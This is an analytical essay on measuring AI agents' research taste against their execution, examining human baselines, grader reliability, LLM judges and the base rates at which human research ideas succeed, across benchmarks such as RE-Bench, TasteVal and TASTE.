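The choice of tasks matters most. On a benchmark where agents score 93% and people 97%, execution looks almost solved. But according to OpenAI's figures, agents need help with or fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. These figures make it much more plausible that AI execution causes a large loss, and that the gap between choosing research directions and carrying out research is much smaller.

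The gap may remain even if execution scores are inflated. OpenAI has not published a comparable success rate for its agents' choices of direction. The Rundown AI reports that people interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In the shadow evaluations, which avoided leaked answers and automatic scoring, reviewers still objected mainly to the agents' choices and conclusions. On that evidence, which covers only two questions, correcting the execution scores would shrink the gap in open-ended research without closing it.

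The correction could have a bigger effect on work like TasteVal's, where letting an AI choose the research direction may not make the results any worse. If it doesn't, and AI execution makes them even slightly worse, then agents are worse at carrying out such research than at directing it.

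## Whether the human comparisons are fair

An agent that finishes 46% of a set of research tasks without help has done poorly if researchers finish 90% of the same tasks, but well if they finish 30%. The researchers' performance is called the human baseline. To compare how well agents choose research directions with how well they carry out research, an evaluator needs a human baseline for each. If the baseline for choosing is harder to beat, agents will look worse at choosing even when they are equally good at both.

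### What a fair baseline requires

Published guidance mostly concerns what evaluators should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. They should justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. A study could follow all of this and still make an unfair comparison, but readers could see how.

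Even when a study discloses everything, it is hard to define equal terms for people and agents. A six-day run gives an agent 144 hours, while a person working eight hours a day gets 48. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can also read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Evaluators can instead give people and agents the same budget, but agents cost so little to run that they would get many more attempts.

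A human baseline also depends on which AI tools people are allowed to use. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Forbidding AI would remove this dependence, but most researchers no longer work without it.

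Some human baselines are partly guesswork. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time, so every task needs a human completion time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that these times are more often guessed than measured for the longest tasks. She gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If people could do the long tasks in half the guessed time, agents would be less impressive at execution than the time horizon implies.

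### RE-Bench: a result that reversed with the budget

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems. Each problem supplies working code and a numerical score to improve. The human baseline came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The winner depended on how much time both sides had.

| Total time per problem | Result |
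|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about 4 times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agent |

Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode with METR's Neev Parikh, describes how people and agents progressed differently over time. People accomplished little in the first two hours because they were getting familiar with the problem, but then kept improving hour after hour. Agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops.

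The two-hour result therefore largely measured how quickly people could get used to unfamiliar code. A researcher who has worked on a project for a year already knows the code, so a two-hour limit is unfair for judging whether agents could replace people on their own projects, though it is reasonable for deciding who should handle a small job that nobody has seen before.

The agents in RE-Bench both chose what to try and carried it out, so the results don't show whether bad choices or bad execution made them fall behind. RE-Bench does show that short tests favour agents. Execution benchmarks often use short tasks, while tests of choosing often compare agents' work with projects that took people months. That difference alone could make agents look better at execution.

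Later models have done far better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which presents METR's runs as passes and failures, gives success rates of 7% for o1, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates can't show whether experts given 32 hours would still win, because a run that barely passes counts the same as one that far exceeds the pass mark. On METR's newer coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

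The time limit still affects comparisons between models. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 was level with GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the full time limit and 10 points ahead at the full limit. Claude Opus trailed both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at every shorter limit but caught up with them at the full limit. If a study compares people with "the best agent", which agent that is could therefore depend on the time limit.

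The best way to divide an agent's time may also have changed. Some agents did best on RE-Bench when evaluators split the available time into many 30-minute attempts and kept the best result. On *OWE-Bench*, two shorter runs did not beat one longer run on any task. Evaluators who still gave agents many short attempts on such tasks would underestimate the agents.

### TasteVal's terms

In TasteVal, human experts and models directed the same coding agent and had equal budgets of GPU time. Other conditions differed, mostly in the experts' favour.

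Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best expert attempt on each task with a model's average over six runs. The experts made 24 runs across eight tasks, an average of three per task. If a model were as good as the experts, a given run would beat the best of three expert runs only a quarter of the time, so its compute multiplier would tend to fall below 1. Claude Opus 4.8, with a multiplier of 0.84, might therefore be as good as a typical expert or better.

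There is a good reason to take the best attempt, since expert performance varied widely and a lab choosing between a model and a researcher cares about good researchers. But it would have been fairer to apply the same rule to both sides, comparing either the average expert with the average run or the best of three with the best of three.

Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only a high-level summary of the problem. This preparation probably made the comparison fairer, because models have absorbed much of the literature in training and could also search the web while an experiment ran.

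The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The ban makes sense for a test of whether a model's judgment matches a person's, because otherwise the human score would partly measure a model. But a lab deciding whether to take a researcher off a project would want to know how well the researcher does when able to consult a model. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test researchers working with a model, so their results can't show that a researcher adds nothing to what a model can do alone.

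The experts were new to the system and had to learn to describe experiments to the Coder in enough detail. In the best expert runs, the monitor rejected about 5.6 experiments per run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the experts' rejected proposals were rejected for missing detail. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten, so they were still learning the system during the test. However, rejected experiments used no GPU time, so they took effort but used little of the budget that determined the experts' score.

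An expert run cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, which is about 32 times the $282 cost of a run by Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents could do much better with the same budget as the experts.

Equal spending would create an imbalance in computing time, though. Thirty-two runs would use up to 1,280 GPU-hours instead of 40, and TasteVal defines taste as getting more from the same computing time. It would be fairer to spend the money on letting the model think longer between experiments.

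Unlike on RE-Bench, the result did not depend much on the time limit. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every run had stopped earlier, Opus 5.5's stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every limit from 10 to 40 GPU-hours. They also saw no clear evidence that the experts would have overtaken the models with more than 40 hours.

The same Coder carried out everyone's experiments, so these terms affect only the score for choosing. The comparison of best with average makes models look worse at choosing, while the ban on AI help and the unfamiliar system make them look better. Opus 5.5's lead over experts working alone is therefore unlikely to come from favorable terms, but it could have a smaller lead, or none, over experts who use AI.

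### Six days against several months

The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days to answer questions that the original authors had worked on for months, and the authors' training runs used far more GPU time. These terms seem harsh, since the reviewers held the agents' papers to the standard of a leading conference.

Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons for thinking more time would not have changed the outcome. The agents in the two main runs spent less than half of the money allotted for running their own model, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The reviewers also objected to the choice of experiments and data rather than to the amount of work. The agents had to answer only one question from each paper, and the paper's authors had helped set the budget for it.

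These reasons are good but incomplete. In the repeat of the table-prediction task, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this partly explains its underpowered experiments. So money was a limit in one of the three runs that used reasoning, although a careful researcher would have planned around it.

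The authors may also have underestimated the budget needed. They had already worked out their own answers, and people who know the answer to a problem tend to forget how long it took to find. Nguyen, for example, found the agent's first hypotheses similar to his own early approaches, but he had months to develop them or try something else.

The six-day limit could therefore have hurt the agents' choice of direction more than their execution. They finished the engineering in that time but fell short in searching for a better approach, which can go on for months. If a human team would also have settled for a weak idea after six days, the deadline explains some of the agents' apparent weakness in choosing.

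The obvious check would be to give researchers who had never worked on these questions the same six days, the same budget, and the same agent to do the engineering. If the original authors graded those papers too, without knowing which ones a person had directed, the difference in grades would show how much the agent's choices had lowered its own.

### Comparing agents with human successes

SnyderBench and *IdeaTaste* used published papers as the human standard. Published papers are a selected sample, because researchers abandon many ideas before writing them up.

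An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that people and agents are equally good at proposing ideas, and that each idea is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 for quality. A researcher tries five ideas and publishes the best one, which will score 83 on average. An evaluator then compares that paper with an agent's idea picked at random. The agent's idea will score 50 on average, 33 points lower, and will win only one comparison in six.

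Now suppose the evaluator also tests execution by giving agents and researchers the same programming task and counting every attempt, including failures. Agents as good as the researchers would win half of these comparisons. Their measured win rates would then be 50% on execution and 17% on choosing research directions, even though they match people at both.

Some of this selection is a legitimate part of taste. A researcher who can recognise the best of five ideas before trying any of them shows good judgment, and an agent that picks at random should score lower. But researchers also learn which ideas are good by trying them, and citations add another round of selection years later. A fair test would compare the ideas that researchers and agents chose before anyone knew the results. Letting agents pick their own best idea might not help them much, since Kanke found no measurable benefit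 over taking the first idea they wrote down.

In SnyderBench, Hall and Myers counted every usable proposal from a model's 15 attempts but compared them with highly cited papers by Snyder, one of political science's leading scholars. A model can therefore lose most comparisons on the value of its questions and still propose better questions than an ordinary political scientist would, or even than Snyder himself would on average. If each Snyder paper were the better of just two ideas he had, a model whose ideas varied in quality exactly as his did would win only a third of the time.

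The selection was probably stronger for questions than for designs, because important questions attract citations. The models did get one kind of help from the summaries of Snyder's papers.

Hall and Myers say they would like to test models against ideas that Snyder has not yet published. That would remove selection by journals and citations, though Snyder would presumably still offer his better ideas. A broader test could use early proposals from many political scientists, including ones they later dropped.

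The human papers in *IdeaTaste* met a less strict standard than Snyder's, since they only had to be released in 2026. But each one described a finished project and was compared with a proposal that an agent had written in at most 20 steps. Being finished gives the papers an advantage in the blind reviews, particularly on expected success, because researchers seldom write up a method that failed.

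The idea-matching scores have different problems. The study calculated the human level by comparing each paper with all the other human papers in its area, which numbered from 1,136 to 5,188. The usual set of AI proposals contained only 300, so there were fewer chances for one to match a given paper. The human papers also exclude abandoned ideas, which makes the comparison even less equal. If four in five human ideas never become papers, agents that proposed the same mix of ideas as people would have only about 60 proposals in 300 of the kind that do.

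*IdeaTaste* tests this objection for two models by increasing the number of proposals 3.8- to 17-fold, to equal the number of human papers. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. Too few proposals therefore can't explain most of the shortfall for those models, even if many of their ideas resembled human ones that failed.

People still had an information advantage, because the agents could read only papers published by the end of 2025, while people who published in August 2026 had seen months of newer work. Researchers who read the same new paper in January might have similar ideas in March. That would raise the human level even if their taste were no better, and more AI proposals would not correct for this advantage.

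### Different standards for execution and for choosing

The table shows how the terms of each study probably affect the agents' scores.

| Study | Human side | AI side | Effect on score for choosing | Effect on score for execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Best of about three experts, without AI help | Average of six runs | Mostly lowers it | None, because both sides use the same Coder |
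| Shadow evaluations | Conference standard, after months of work | Six days per question | Lowers it | Lowers it less |
| SnyderBench | Highly cited papers by one scholar | All usable proposals | Lowers it, especially for questions | Not tested |
| IdeaTaste | Papers that researchers finished | All proposals, 20 steps each | Lowers it | Not tested |

In all four studies, the main bias makes agents look worse at choosing. Execution tests are often more favorable to agents because the human results include failed attempts. On RE-Bench, for example, the human result includes the 18% of expert attempts that scored zero. MLE-Bench is one exception, because it awards medals according to where an agent would have placed among the human contestants, and an average contestant would win nothing.

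This mismatch supports the view that the measured gap is partly an artifact. It also limits what we can conclude from the results on SnyderBench and *IdeaTaste*. The agents tested there fell short of published successes on some measures, but could still have better ideas than most researchers have on an ordinary day.

TasteVal is the only one of the four studies in which people made their choices under the same computing budget as the models, and the only one in which the best model did better than the people. The equal budget may explain why agents' weakness at choosing did not appear there, but so may the quick, reliable scores that TasteVal gave and the other studies did not.

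Some of the evidence for a weakness doesn't depend on a human baseline. The agent that tested six signals and concluded that no signal could work made a reasoning error, and it would be an error whoever made it. A baseline is still needed to find out whether people make such errors less often under the same deadline.

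## Whether the quality of a research direction can be scored

Even a fair human baseline is of little use if graders can't tell good research directions from bad ones. Most scores for choosing directions depend on graders' opinions of ideas. If those opinions are close to random, a low score may reflect the grading more than the agent.

### How TASTE turned opinions into labels

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark shows how hard it is to get experts to agree about proposals. *TASTE* began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one, such as why defences against hostile prompts pass their tests and then fail in real use. The final set had 45 questions, and a scaffold around Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each, so every comparison was between two AI-written proposals.

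Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed the proposals in two pairs and revised their scores. To measure reliability, the team checked how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair.

Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, agreement reached 68%, but only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. For all other combinations of confidence and stage, it stayed between 42% and 59%. Averaging two partners' pre-discussion scores gave 57%, so talking did more than cancel out random errors.

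The benchmark uses only judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after the discussions, and only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the total to 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

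This filtering keeps the easier cases. Nearly three quarters of all scores were 2s and 3s, so a two-point difference is an unusually clear contrast. The 77% measures how well researchers recognise such contrasts, and they would probably agree less often about two decent ideas. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with a single person.

The 77% estimate is approximate. Often no single researcher outside the labeller's own pair had graded both proposals, so the team compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where the team could use the more typical method of comparing one researcher's scores for both proposals, *TASTE* reports 83% agreement.

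Without the filtering, the grading could easily have missed a real difference. The team also had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the tie is weak evidence that the proposals were equally good.

### What scores of 60% and 77% show

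Claude Fable 5 scored 60% on only 92 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70% (0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92)). The researchers scored 77% on 85 pairs, which gives an interval of about 68% to 86%. The real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal and so are not independent.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and its lead over the others could be luck. If all 19 had guessed at random, they would have averaged 50%, and the highest score would typically have been about 60%. They actually averaged 52%, so as a group they showed almost no ability to predict which proposals the researchers preferred. However, Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

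The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers depends on which pairs are counted. On the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most frequent proposals, the researchers scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, the researchers scored 76%, while Fable 5 scored 69% when it could see the questions and 61% when it could not.

It did much worse on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. With the question visible, it scored 31%, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%. Random errors would have left them near 50%, so the models probably shared a bias. Their written justifications suggest they favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the grading instructions told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on these pairs by an average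 of 17 points. Some of the apparent lack of taste was therefore a failure to follow the grading instructions.

### What random errors in the labels do

Some of the labels must be wrong, since researchers often disagree with them. Let q be the probability that a label picks the better proposal, and p the probability that a model or person does. If their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

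agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Solving for p gives the accuracy behind a given agreement rate:

p = (agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

If the labels are right 85% of the time, Fable 5's 60% agreement with them implies an accuracy of about 64%, and the researchers' 77% agreement implies about 89%. Nobody knows how accurate the labels are, but 85% is plausible because, if the researchers who set the labels and those who checked them were equally accurate, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time.

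| Labels that are right | Researchers' accuracy | Fable 5's accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.0% | 60.0% | 17.0 |
| 95% | 80.0% | 61.1% | 18.9 |
| 85% | 88.6% | 64.3% | 24.3 |
| 77% | 100.0% | 68.5% | 31.5 |

Random errors therefore make the difference between people and models on the same test look smaller than it is, so they can't explain why models score below people. In a rough check of the correction, Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the label.

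Errors in the labels can distort a comparison between an agent's score for choosing research directions and its score for execution. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time at both. If a program grades its code without error, the agent scores 90% on execution. If the labels used to grade its choices are right 85% of the time, it scores only 78% on choosing (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15). The agent looks 12 points worse at choosing than at coding, and even an agent with perfect judgment would score only 85% on choosing.

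Random noise therefore supports the view that the gap is an artifact when a study reports a low AI score for choosing directions and has no human score for comparison. But if people took the same test, noise counts against that view, because the true loss from having AI choose is larger than the measured loss.

### How consistent conference reviewers are

Peer review is another way to score research, but Kirgis and colleagues avoided it in their shadow evaluations because conference reviewers are overstretched and their decisions are partly random. They cite two experiments at NeurIPS, where the two papers they used had been submitted. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees.

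Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the 2021 committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 committees disagreed on a similar share, 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

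The committees were much better at identifying weak papers than at picking out the best. A paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. But in 89% of cases where one committee chose a paper for a talk or other special attention, the other did not. Scores are therefore likely to be noisier when graders have to recognise outstanding research directions than when they have to catch bad ones.

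This makes the two rejections in the shadow evaluations more credible than two acceptances would have been. If each paper had the average rejected paper's 15% chance of being accepted by a second set of reviewers, the chance of both being accepted would be only about 2%. The original authors' low scores make that even less likely, unless those authors were biased against the agents' work.

More careful reading would probably not remove the disagreement among reviewers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimated that reviewers' subjective opinions cause about half the variation in scores, and used simulations to trace the 2014 results to those opinions. Few reviewers know a paper as well as its authors do, yet even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time in a 2021 survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues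 describe.

One person's opinion of an idea also changes over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 57 researchers rated the same idea in two rounds, along with AI-generated ones. Their average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.61 points on a ten-point scale. That is slightly more than the 0.56 points by which human ideas outscored AI ideas after execution in Si and colleagues' experiment. If a study graded human ideas in one round and AI ideas in another, such drift could look like a difference in quality.

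### Whether language models can replace expert graders

Experts are expensive, so many studies have language models grade ideas instead. Some comparisons with people are encouraging. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 AI-written proposals had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. However, an average of two scores is less noisy than either one, which makes a higher correlation easier to reach. A third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other would have had a correlation of about 0.63 with their average, so the models were probably slightly worse than another expert.

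In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts more often (68%) than the experts agreed with one another (58%). In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), model judges and human annotators picked the same proposal in 77% of about 60 comparisons on likely impact and 72% of about 60 on originality.

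Models have done worse at judging novelty. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected submissions to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had agreed on their originality. They asked six models to choose the more novel of two ideas, either both written by humans or one by a human and one by an AI. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which, could reverse its choice on more than half of the pairs. Accuracy shifted by 50 points or more in some cases and sometimes fell below chance. The same change in wording made one model more accurate and another less so, and neither more reasoning nor access to related papers helped much.

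The mistakes were not just close calls. Sternlicht and colleagues gave a computer science professor 30 pairs, each with one human idea and one AI idea, including 25 pairs that their strongest judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time, without knowing which was which.

Model judges may also favour AI-written questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) describes an experiment in which models read the background literature of a published paper and proposed five research questions. Model judges tended to rate the best of the five as more novel than the published paper's own question. Taking the best of five gives the models an advantage, but human experts who compared the questions preferred the published one far more often than the judges did. The experts found many of the AI questions too narrow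 or too close to a single earlier paper, which the judges often missed unless asked about it directly.

Model judges also tend to avoid harsh verdicts. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), they avoided the label "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, gave too many scores in the middle of a five-point scale, which makes good and bad ideas look more alike.

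These results conflict less than they seem to. *IdeaScientist* and *The Alien Space of Science* compared AI-written work with other AI-written work, which is enough for ranking models. Evidence for a gap between choosing and carrying out research requires comparing AI ideas with human ones, and the judges were less dependable in those comparisons. In the study of research questions, the judges erred in the AI's favour, so relying on them would be more likely to hide a weakness at choosing than to suggest a false one.

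### When graders share a bias

A bias that graders share can make a good model score worse than people who judge less well, but random errors can't. Suppose graders always prefer the more familiar of two proposals, and the more familiar one is better in 80 of 100 pairs. The graders always agree with one another but are right only 80% of the time. If the score is agreement with the graders, a model that always picks the better proposal gets 80% and each grader gets 100%, even though the model is 20 points more accurate.

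High agreement among graders therefore doesn't prove that their labels are right. Correcting for random errors doesn't help either, because the correction assumes that the people being tested and the people who set the labels make mistakes independently of each other.

The researchers in *TASTE* tended to prefer whichever proposal in a pair five models rated as newer (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51), so there is little sign that they favored familiar ideas. The models' own preferences had little or no relation to their novelty ratings. They mostly chose the proposal they considered more important, but their importance ratings predicted the researchers' choices poorly. This suggests that models and researchers weigh the same qualities differently, though it doesn't show whose weighting is better.

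*Ideation Arena* (2026) checked experts' votes on AI proposals for a related bias, a preference for proposals that resembled the existing "seed" paper each task came from. It found none, as models whose proposals stayed closer to the seed papers ranked no higher (a correlation of −0.04). Experts slightly preferred longer proposals, which won 53% to 59% of comparisons between models of similar rank.

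The risk is greater in the shadow evaluations, because the graders had their own answers to defend. Adding a second grader from the same team would not fix this, but adding an expert who had approached the problem differently might.

### Whether a good question is a target that can be hit

Noise and bias are both departures from a correct answer, but there may be no correct answer about how valuable a research question is. Hall and Myers raise this possibility because the human graders on SnyderBench did not consistently agree on which questions were more valuable. They suggest that a good question may be what the economist Alex Imas calls a "relational good", something people value because a human created it, whatever its objective merits. If so, a model has no correct answer to find, and its low score for choosing questions is not a failure of judgment.

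The graders' disagreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If each grader independently preferred Snyder's question 60% of the time on every pair, two graders would agree on only 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), close to the 50% expected by chance, but Snyder's questions would still win clearly over many comparisons. The graders also did not know which proposals came from a model, so they could hardly have valued a question for its human origin unless they guessed it from the writing.

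The discussions for *TASTE* give some idea of how much disagreement between researchers is about questions with no right answer. *TASTE* used Claude Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 32% of them, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers had found it confusing, or one did not know about earlier work. More time and better writing could prevent many of these. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings, and an experiment could settle that. Only 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently, where there may be no fact to settle. The rest came from unclear instructions and other causes. However, these were AI safety proposals, and political scientists may disagree more about what matters.

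A prediction can be right or wrong even when the value it predicts depends on people's opinions. The price of a house depends on what buyers want, but an estimate of next year's price can still be accurate. A researcher can also correctly predict that a question will matter to the field in five years. Several tests use later events as the standard. *IdeaTaste* used papers published the following year, and HindSight, one of the tests listed in *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), uses the citations that later papers receive.

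*TastyBench* ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations and compared that ranking with a model's ranking of their core ideas. With only 38 papers, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.57, so the test could easily miss moderate skill. Papers on fashionable topics or by well-known authors also get more citations, so the measure still includes some of the social influence that an objective outcome was supposed to remove.

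Jaffe and Sherburn scored the results of experiments instead of relying on opinions. That works for experiment design because each TasteVal task comes with a goal. A researcher choosing between two problems has no common scale for comparing their results, and usually only one of the problems gets studied. A direction's failure doesn't show that choosing it was a mistake, because good researchers also pursue many ideas that don't work.

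## How often human research ideas fail

Most of the ideas that human researchers try don't work either. An agent that fails nine times in ten may not be unusual if people attempting the same kind of research fail as often. The base rate is the share of research ideas of a given kind that succeed, whoever proposes them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a system that tries to improve on a published paper, also notes that human scientists' ideas, like those of AI, don't always work.

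This objection weakens any study that reports a low success rate for agents without a human rate to compare it with. It doesn't affect a study that measures both, because a low base rate lowers both.

### Success rates of human ideas

The evidence closest to AI research comes from retests of published ideas. Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, usually with results that seemed to show an improvement. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 of these changes under the same conditions and found that many did not improve performance.

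Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, did the same for 19 other changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on identical data and compared their average accuracy on 12 tests. Six changes beat the unmodified model by more than twice the usual variation between runs, seven made no clear difference and six made the model worse. Among 19 changes, a few will look good by chance. After they corrected for this, only two improvements remained, and training with one of those two repeatedly broke down at 3 billion parameters.

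Even the last remaining change, Softpick, is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues estimated the variation between runs from only three runs of the unmodified model. A test that allows for such a small sample gives Softpick a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19 to correct for the number of changes gives 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Software companies have much larger samples from A/B tests, in which they show a changed version of a product to some users and the old version to others, then compare how the two groups behave. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects success rates from several companies, and Spotify's *Beyond Winning* adds a more recent figure.

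| Ideas | Share that succeeded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer changes | 32% (6 of 19) | Better than the unmodified model |
| Transformer changes | 11% (2 of 19) | Still better after correcting for 19 tests |
| Transformer changes | 5% (1 of 19) | Also trained stably at the larger size |
| Microsoft | 33% | Improved the product's main measure |
| Bing | 15% | Same |
| Spotify, two largest testing divisions | about 12% | Improved a key measure and harmed none |
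| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | Improved the product's main measure |
| Airbnb search | 8% | Same |

Many failed ideas do harm. Dmitriev (2016) reports that a third of the ideas Microsoft tested helped, a third made no significant difference and a third made things worse.

The product figures are only a rough guide to research. Kohavi and colleagues call them ballpark estimates because companies count successes differently. Spotify attributes its low rate partly to years of earlier improvements, and many of its experiments test maintenance work that nobody expects to please users. A strong research baseline is similarly hard to beat because earlier researchers have already made the easy gains. But researchers can rework an idea for months and call it a success if the tenth version works, whereas Spotify counts each restart of an experiment separately. *Automated Researchers Can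 Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers to compare with AI agents' ideas, but does not treat the comparison as direct, because the people had no chance to iterate.

The Transformer figures are closer in subject but could be too high or too low. Every change had already looked good enough to publish, so the success rate among all the changes researchers tried is probably lower. But Zhao and colleagues trained every model with the same general settings, and some changes might have worked with settings chosen for them. One combination that made no clear difference at 1.2 billion parameters performed best at 3 billion.

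Success rates for AI ideas depend just as much on which ideas are counted and what qualifies as success. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* cites a project that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to genuine innovations. That is a success rate of 0.4%, but the total includes every idea generated, and a genuine innovation is a much higher bar than beating a baseline. If an agent beat a baseline 10% of the time, its success rate would look normal compared with Booking.com's and poor compared with Microsoft's.

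### One success in fifteen runs

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) report the kind of result that the base-rate objection targets. They took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the earlier methods that the paper had beaten. An agent built on GPT-5 then had to invent a method that beat the best earlier method, the baseline. It made three runs at each task, each limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use.

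The agent beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs, on a task about explaining which parts of a time series a model relies on. The reported improvement of 11.5% is the average of two measures. The agent did 31% better than the baseline on one and 8% worse on the other, so whether even that run counts as a success depends on the scoring.

If every run has the same probability p of success, the probability of at most one success in 15 runs is

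(1 − p)^15 + 15p(1 − p)^14

This probability is about 55% if p is 10%, and about 3.5% if p is 30%. The result would therefore be unsurprising at Booking.com's success rate but surprising at Microsoft's. The exact 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate runs from about 0.2% to 32%, which includes nearly every human rate in the table. The real uncertainty is larger, because three runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

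A study that could settle the matter would have to be far bigger. Suppose agents succeed 5% of the time and people 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 435 attempts on each side. Kohavi and colleagues give a rule of thumb that comes close:

n = 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, 0.05, and σ² is the variance of a single attempt, which is about 0.069 when 7.5% of attempts succeed. The rule gives 444. The agent's 435 runs would cost at most $4,350 in model use. If each human attempt took 103 hours, the average in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the human side would take one person about 22 years of work. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer attempts, about 36 on each side to tell 5% from 30%.

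The agent also made about eight attempts per run at each task's main goal, so a single run could have tested several ideas. If each attempt had been an independent idea with a 10% chance of success, 57% of runs would have contained at least one success (1 − 0.9^8), and one in 15 would be far too few. But the attempts were not independent. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs of a task about learning new material without forgetting the old, and found that every method followed the same template. A low base rate does not explain why the agent had time to try several ideas but spent it on variations of one.

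### When the idea was known to work

Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran the agent with a hint that described the core idea of the missing method. That idea had already beaten the baseline in the original paper, so the usual failure rate of research ideas can't explain why the agent failed with it. In the table below, a score of 1 matches the published method, and the averages count a run with no valid result as 0.

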